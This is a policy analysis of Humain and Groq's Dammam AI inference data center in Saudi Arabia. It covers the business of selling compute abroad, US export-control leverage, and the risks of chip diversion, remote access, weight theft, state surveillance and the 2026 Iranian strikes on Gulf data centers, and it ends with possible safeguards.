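Saudi Arabia wants to sell computing power abroad much as it sells oil. Only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing are in the kingdom, Semafor reported after interviewing Amin. Later contracts are also with foreign customers. The American video company Luma AI agreed to take all of a planned 100-megawatt cluster, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian model developer Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin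 systems, 50 are for an unnamed US customer.

Humain is also using its own money to create demand. Amin says its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers or employing people in the country (Hancock 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*).

Saudi Arabia's "cloud-first" policy for government bodies and its rules on data sovereignty and personal data create demand for data centers inside the kingdom. Foreign customers, however, may worry that Saudi law will apply to their data. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law to address this concern. It would let some data centers on Saudi soil operate under another country's law, a little like embassies. For a company with 99% of its customers abroad, the draft law matters more than the domestic rules. It could also make it less clear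 which government can inspect a given rack.

Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Saudi Arabia's data centers had a combined 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* reports that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal expects the whole country to reach 1 gigawatt by 2030. That is about half of Humain's own target for that year.

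In November 2026 Humain signed loans of up to $667 million from a state infrastructure fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the split as $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for power lines and substations that could eventually serve a gigawatt. So Humain is preparing for gigawatt scale, but the loans would buy chips for little more than 1% of its 2030 target.

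### Would the Gulf have bought Chinese chips?

Like the Diffusion Rule's opponents, supporters of the deals warn that Gulf states would buy Chinese chips if they couldn't get American ones. Soliman extends this argument to the wider region and wants clear US standards to draw emerging markets there away from Chinese technology.

China's weak point in 2025 was supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would stay in China. Nvidia alone had just promised Humain several hundred thousand over five years. China could have sold the Gulf some chips, perhaps enough for a showpiece project, but not nearly enough to replace the American offer.

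That may not last, because Chinese output can grow. In November 2026 the US also approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). If Chinese buyers can get American chips, Huawei may have more of its own to export. It is also odd to treat the Gulf as a prize that China must not win when Washington lets companies sell American chips to China directly.

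Humain's vow not to buy from Huawei can be used to argue for or against the deals. If Humain would keep the vow even without access to American chips, the Chinese alternative was never much of a threat. Supporters can answer that Humain made the vow because American chips were on offer, which is plausible but very hard to test. Buying American chips also doesn't keep Chinese AI out. Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Fortune noted, and those models run well on American hardware.

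The argument fits an inference site like Dammam better in one respect. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, so Chinese chips are a more realistic substitute. But when Saudi buyers looked beyond Groq, they went to Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so Groq's main competitors in Dammam were also American.

### Gulf money and power

Supporters also argue that Gulf money and electricity help American AI grow faster than it could at home. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, doubts that the US can win without partners who have "massive capital" and "ready access to energy". Cisco is a partner in AMD's joint venture with Humain, so McGurk is not neutral, but his point about energy is serious. If American data centers are waiting years for grid connections, a chip that can run in Abu Dhabi now is more useful than one that sits idle in Virginia for lack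 of power.

The Biden administration took the opposite view when it designed the Diffusion Rule to keep frontier training in the United States. While advanced chips are scarce, each one sent to the Gulf is one an American site doesn't get. Computing power is also a strategic asset, and a country that lets it move abroad for cheap electricity may struggle to bring it back. This objection is strong against the Abu Dhabi campus, which would hold about 2.5 million chips at Soliman's ratio, but much weaker against Humain's 35,000 chips.

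The argument that Saudi Arabia offers "massive capital" has also weakened. Hancock reports that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund has told its companies to draw less on state money, and Humain is now looking for outside investors for a $2.5 billion data center fund. Some of the capital in the May deals was American. Saudi power is also not quite as readily available as advertised. Nexithon Technologies sees timely grid connections as the kingdom's real shortage.

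Dammam is the supporters' best example. Groq had customers it couldn't serve, and Aramco was willing to pay for a data center. The LPUs came from an older 14-nanometer process, so they did not compete with Nvidia's latest GPUs for the most advanced production lines. The United States seems to have lost no computing capacity.

Being close to users was a weaker reason to build there. A signal's round trip takes at least 0.1 seconds between the Gulf and the eastern United States, and about 0.03 seconds between a data center and a user 3,200 kilometers away. At the 500 tokens per second that Humain claims, a 500-token answer takes one second to write, so a local data center might save 7 or 8% of the wait. That is useful for voice assistants but barely noticeable for most other uses.

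### Does dependence give Washington leverage?

Lutnick presented the Emirati agreement as a way to extend American technology to a strategic partner with "strong security guarantees". The reasoning is that a country that runs its AI on American chips will need American approval for the next generation, and will act in ways that secure it.

G42 is good evidence for this. In 2024, it promised to stop buying Chinese equipment before it could get the chips it wanted. It is now testing a system that would let US officials see who uses its clusters, although a US official who praised the system called it voluntary. Under the July 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their license-free status. G42 executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Soliman told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors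 partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

The buyer made each of these concessions while still waiting for something it wanted. Once the chips are delivered, the US can stop sending new ones but cannot easily take back the old ones, which will keep working for years. US leverage returns as the hardware ages, so it is strongest just before a big delivery and weakest just after. Washington also gave up some of that leverage in July, when it let UAE government agencies import chips without a license and set no end date. BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran. Gulf governments also have leverage, because Washington may be reluctant to cut off an ally whose bases or money it needs.

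The hardware in Dammam might deepen the dependence. Groq's compiler plans every step of a program in advance, so whoever holds the racks would probably need Groq's software to run a new model well on them. GPUs are easier to keep useful without the manufacturer's help. But this leverage belongs primarily to Groq, a private company with its own reasons to keep a customer happy, and it shrinks as Humain adds other suppliers. Losing Groq's support in early 2025 would have badly damaged the Saudi inference business, but by late 2026 Humain could have moved at least some of the work to AMD's chips.

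## What could go wrong at a Gulf data center

The risk from chips in the Gulf depends largely on what the chips can do. Export policy mainly concerns frontier-relevant compute, meaning computing capacity large enough, and of the right kind, to affect the training or large-scale use of the most capable AI models.

### How much computing power Dammam has

Groq's 19,000 LPUs look like a lot or very little, depending on the measure. By total processing performance, each LPU scores about 6,000 and an Nvidia H100 about 15,800, so the site equals

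$$\frac{19{,}000 \times 6{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 7{,}200 \text{ H100s}$$

By memory, with 0.23 gigabytes on an LPU and 80 on an H100, it equals

$$\frac{19{,}000 \times 0.23}{80} = \frac{4{,}370}{80} \approx 55 \text{ H100s}$$

The number of chips is the least certain input. It comes from Ross's speech at the opening, which Middle East AI News reported, and no outsider has published a count. The first result also overstates the site's capacity for training, because it uses the LPU's speed on 8-bit whole numbers. Developers train models mostly with floating-point numbers, often 16 bits long. At 16 bits, an LPU does 188 trillion floating-point operations per second and an H100 about 990 trillion, so the site would be equivalent to about 3,600 H100s.

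Memory is the bigger obstacle to training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, to hold the weight itself, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections. Dammam's 4.4 terabytes could hold about 270 billion weights this way, with no room left for intermediate results. Even that would require all the chips to work as one machine, which Groq's published design does not allow. Training would also be slow. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is usually estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 19,000 LPUs would need more than five months to perform that many.

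So the Dammam data center is not relevant to training frontier models, but the 35,000 GB300s that the US government approved for Humain in November 2025 are, because they have plenty of memory and about the same processing performance as 130,000 H100s.

Inference is harder to dismiss now than when Groq planned the site. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and AI agents call a model repeatedly for hours. Training now also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Generating these attempts is inference, which can take much of the computing power and can run on different chips from those that adjust the weights.

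If the Dammam site reached Ross's target of 25 million tokens per second, it could run 50,000 agents at once, each writing 500 tokens per second. Those agents would be useful to both a software company and an intelligence agency, but their value depends on the model they run. The OpenAI models that Humain and Groq deployed in August 2025 are now well behind the best. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill about 4,350 LPUs, so the whole site could hold four copies.

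### Diversion

BIS extended its chip controls to Saudi Arabia in 2023 largely because it feared chips would end up in China. Diversion from Dammam would matter only if someone got chips out unnoticed and the buyer could use them. There is no public evidence that any of Groq's chips have left the site.

Chip theft is a much greater concern for the Nvidia GPUs that Humain is buying now than for the LPUs that Groq installed in Dammam in 2024. A thief who took 1% of the LPUs would have 190, too few to hold a 120-billion-parameter model even at half a byte per weight, and would need Groq's compiler to run anything new on them. The same share of the 27,000 GPUs in Humain's latest plan would be 270 of the most sought-after chips in the world, which run standard software and work well in groups of eight.

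### Remote access

A user barred from buying US chips doesn't need to smuggle them if it can rent them remotely. Semafor reported that Humain and Groq's inference hub had users in more than 130 countries by August 2025. That count is weak evidence of a problem, because an online service with open developer sign-up will soon have users nearly everywhere. It would be more useful to know whether a Chinese AI lab or military contractor could buy a large amount of capacity there, but neither Humain nor Groq has published how it screens customers.

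The barred user's gain depends on what it can rent. GroqCloud's ordinary customers send in text and get text back. They don't control the chips, so they can't train a model there. They could generate a lot of training data, but a Chinese lab could do that at home with the same open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. GroqCloud would let the lab generate data faster and in larger amounts, which would help if it is short of chips, but it wouldn't give the lab any new capability.

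A customer who rents a GPU cluster usually gets control of the machines and can train on them. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access fits that kind of contract better. The rule covers large amounts of computing power, so many small GroqCloud accounts would probably fall outside it.

### Theft of model weights

The Diffusion Rule controlled model weights out of fear that they would be stolen. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying for the research or training. This risk is serious only when the weights are valuable and secret.

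Humain put two OpenAI models on Groq's chips in Dammam, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s latest open-source models on Groq platform inside Saudi Arabia* (2025). Both models have open weights, which anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing by breaking in to copy them. Customers' own modified models and the text they send in would be more tempting targets.

The newer Saudi projects could also put the weights of closed models at risk. Wang reports in *Iran conflict threatens Gulf data center boom as attacks mount* that Elon Musk's xAI is working with Humain on a site of about 500 megawatts. If xAI runs its closed models there, their weights have to be there too. Thieves can target data centers in Virginia as well, but in Saudi Arabia a foreign government also has power over the building and the people who work in it. Developers can encrypt weights and limit which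 staff can reach them, but encryption only partly protects against that government's power.

### Surveillance and the law that applies

The LPU's weaknesses do not reduce the risk that the Saudi state itself might use the data center for surveillance. Reading, translating and sorting intercepted messages is inference, the work Groq's chips do best. At Ross's target speed, the site could generate about 60,000 tokens a day for each of Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million people, and models process text faster than they generate it.

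One concern is that the Saudi government could use the Dammam data center for surveillance, though there is no public evidence that anyone has. The concern is based on who controls the data center and on past Saudi conduct. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. Humain offers the OpenAI models to public institutions as well as companies. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent in a case about access to government critics' accounts.

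Refusing Groq a license would probably have done little to prevent surveillance, because a government can sort messages with smaller models on a modest number of ordinary GPUs. But cheap, fast inference would still make it easier to watch everyone instead of a few suspects. Open-weight models solve the theft problem but make surveillance harder to stop, because OpenAI can't switch off a model that Humain has downloaded the way it can close the account of a customer who misuses ChatGPT.

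Everything users do with those models in Dammam is subject to Saudi legal and data-sovereignty requirements, according to w.media's *HUMAIN’s sovereign data centers and Groq to deliver OpenAI’S new models* (2025). American law may also apply, because the 2018 CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls abroad. Both governments could then have a legal claim to the data of a customer in a third country, such as Kenya. That depends partly on whether Groq or Humain holds the data, which is unclear, as is the ownership of the site.

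### The strikes of 2026

Gulf data centers have already been attacked in war, a danger the chip rules were never designed to address. Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, soon after the US and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region.

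Amazon splits each cloud region into zones, separate data centers that can take over from each other if one site has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this usual backup plan failed because the March strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once.

An April strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again, according to Atalan's *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. On July 21, after a truce had broken down, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another attack there and called the site the "digital eye" of US Central Command (The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026)). Satellite images that month showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain, which supports the claim of a strike but not the description of the target. The United States also attacked an Iranian data center, and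 the two sides had attacked at least five by early August, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had restored their services elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

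There is no public report of damage to Groq's data center in Dammam, but the fighting has come close. Bahrain is about 50 kilometers away across the water. Dammam's airport has been attacked repeatedly, including on October 11 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *GACA*, 2026) and on October 21, when an attack killed two people and injured eight (Arab News' *Dammam’s King Fahd airport resumes operations after attack kills 2*, 2026). On November 25, Yemen's Iran-allied Houthis claimed an attack on the Ras Tanura refinery, up the coast from Dammam, where the Saudi-led coalition said it had shot down four drones (Reuters' *Yemen's Houthis say they attacked Saudi oil refinery and Riyadh financial district*, 2026).

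### Did the strikes fail?

These attacks seem like a strong reason not to put scarce chips in the Gulf, but Soliman (2026) disagrees in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. He argues that Iran tried to frighten investors and failed, because the region still has state investors who can wait for returns, cheap energy and a good location between large markets. He also thinks the Gulf can defend its data centers. By his figures, 150 of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of its 5,208 drones had got through by May 6, so defenders stopped about 95% of the total.

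That is a good record for protecting a country but a less reassuring one for protecting a building. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ drones hits is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

which passes 50% at 14 drones and reaches 90% at 45. At an assumed $50,000 each, 14 drones would cost $700,000. Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at $30 billion to $50 billion. One hit wouldn't destroy a whole campus, but it might not have to. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, points out that an attacker can take a data center offline by knocking out some of its chillers.

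Soliman wrote in May, before the July strike and before Amazon admitted that some data was permanently lost. Investors have also been more nervous than he suggested. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* reports that Pure DC, a British developer, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion. Atalan notes that Indian data centers received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, some from Gulf customers. OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has also pulled back from other foreign sites, so the war may not be the reason.

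Soliman has been mostly right so far on the central point about money, though. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Humain says its construction is on schedule and that Amazon plans to offer up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. On October 22, the morning after the deadly attack on Dammam's airport, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported a new contract on the Red Sea side of the country. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported Humain's expanded Nvidia order the same day. The parties had presumably negotiated for months before the attack, but they did so during the war.

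The strikes may affect where companies build more than whether they build. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, an Iran specialist who spoke to The New Arab, expects investors to avoid the coast facing Iran and prefer sites inland or in western Saudi Arabia. Neom fits that prediction, but Dammam is on the coast facing Iran. The west is also within range. In October, the coalition said it had shot down drones in the Madinah region.

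Losing Groq's Dammam data center would do less damage than losing a large GPU campus. An inference site mostly holds copies of models that exist elsewhere, and GroqCloud could send much of its traffic to other data centers if they had spare capacity. A strike on a training cluster could interrupt months of work and destroy chips that might take a long time to replace.

### What safeguards would catch

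An audit is the simplest check on diversion. Inspectors could match serial numbers against the license, and Dammam's 19,000 chips fill only about 300 racks. Audits detect theft after it happens, so they deter it more than they prevent it. Counting racks also doesn't show who is using them.

Location checks could help track the chips between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A reply that fast to a server in Dammam would rule out China but not Iran. The chip needs secure hardware or software to prove its identity, and it is not public whether Groq's first-generation chips have either. The checks would not detect remote users, because the chips they rent never move.

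Customer screening is the main defense against barred users. It should work well for Humain's large contracts, where a few companies rent tens of megawatts each and a US official could ask about every company. Screening is much harder for a service with hundreds of thousands of small accounts, some of which may belong to resellers. Watching for unusually heavy use would help, since a barred lab would need a lot of capacity to gain much.

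An American operator would make several of these checks more credible. Its staff and executives would face US penalties for ignoring a diversion or a suspicious customer, and it could keep control over access to model weights. It would still have to obey Saudi law, so it would risk its business there by refusing to help with surveillance. Having an American operator may also make a site a more attractive target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of technology targets that included sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Responsible Statecraft blames Washington for using the same commercial cloud for military work. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether the Amazon sites hosted military work, which suggests that American ownership was enough to make them targets.

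Governments could give large data center campuses their own air defense batteries or cover data centers through the national system, and Soliman thinks they may do both. He asks whether a 50-megawatt site deserves the same protection as a 5-gigawatt one. Groq's sites average less than 4 megawatts, so its Dammam data center is unlikely to get its own missile battery. A company that sells protective walls and blast-proof panels estimates that they add about 5 to 7% to construction costs. They might stop shrapnel, but an insurance executive told CNN that owners can do little to harden a data center against bombs and drones.

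Moving the computing work to other data centers is more promising. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) quotes the consultant Jesse Marks, who wants contracts that let critical AI systems shift to allied countries within minutes. Atalan proposes that Gulf states back each other up, though a war could knock out data centers in several of them at once. He also recommends spare capacity in places such as India and the United States. Moving should be fairly easy for GroqCloud's foreign customers. It is harder for Saudi public bodies, because Humain promises them that their data will stay in the kingdom. Responsible Statecraft reports that in March, Gulf governments with similar rules found they could not legally move their most sensitive data out of the region while it was under attack.
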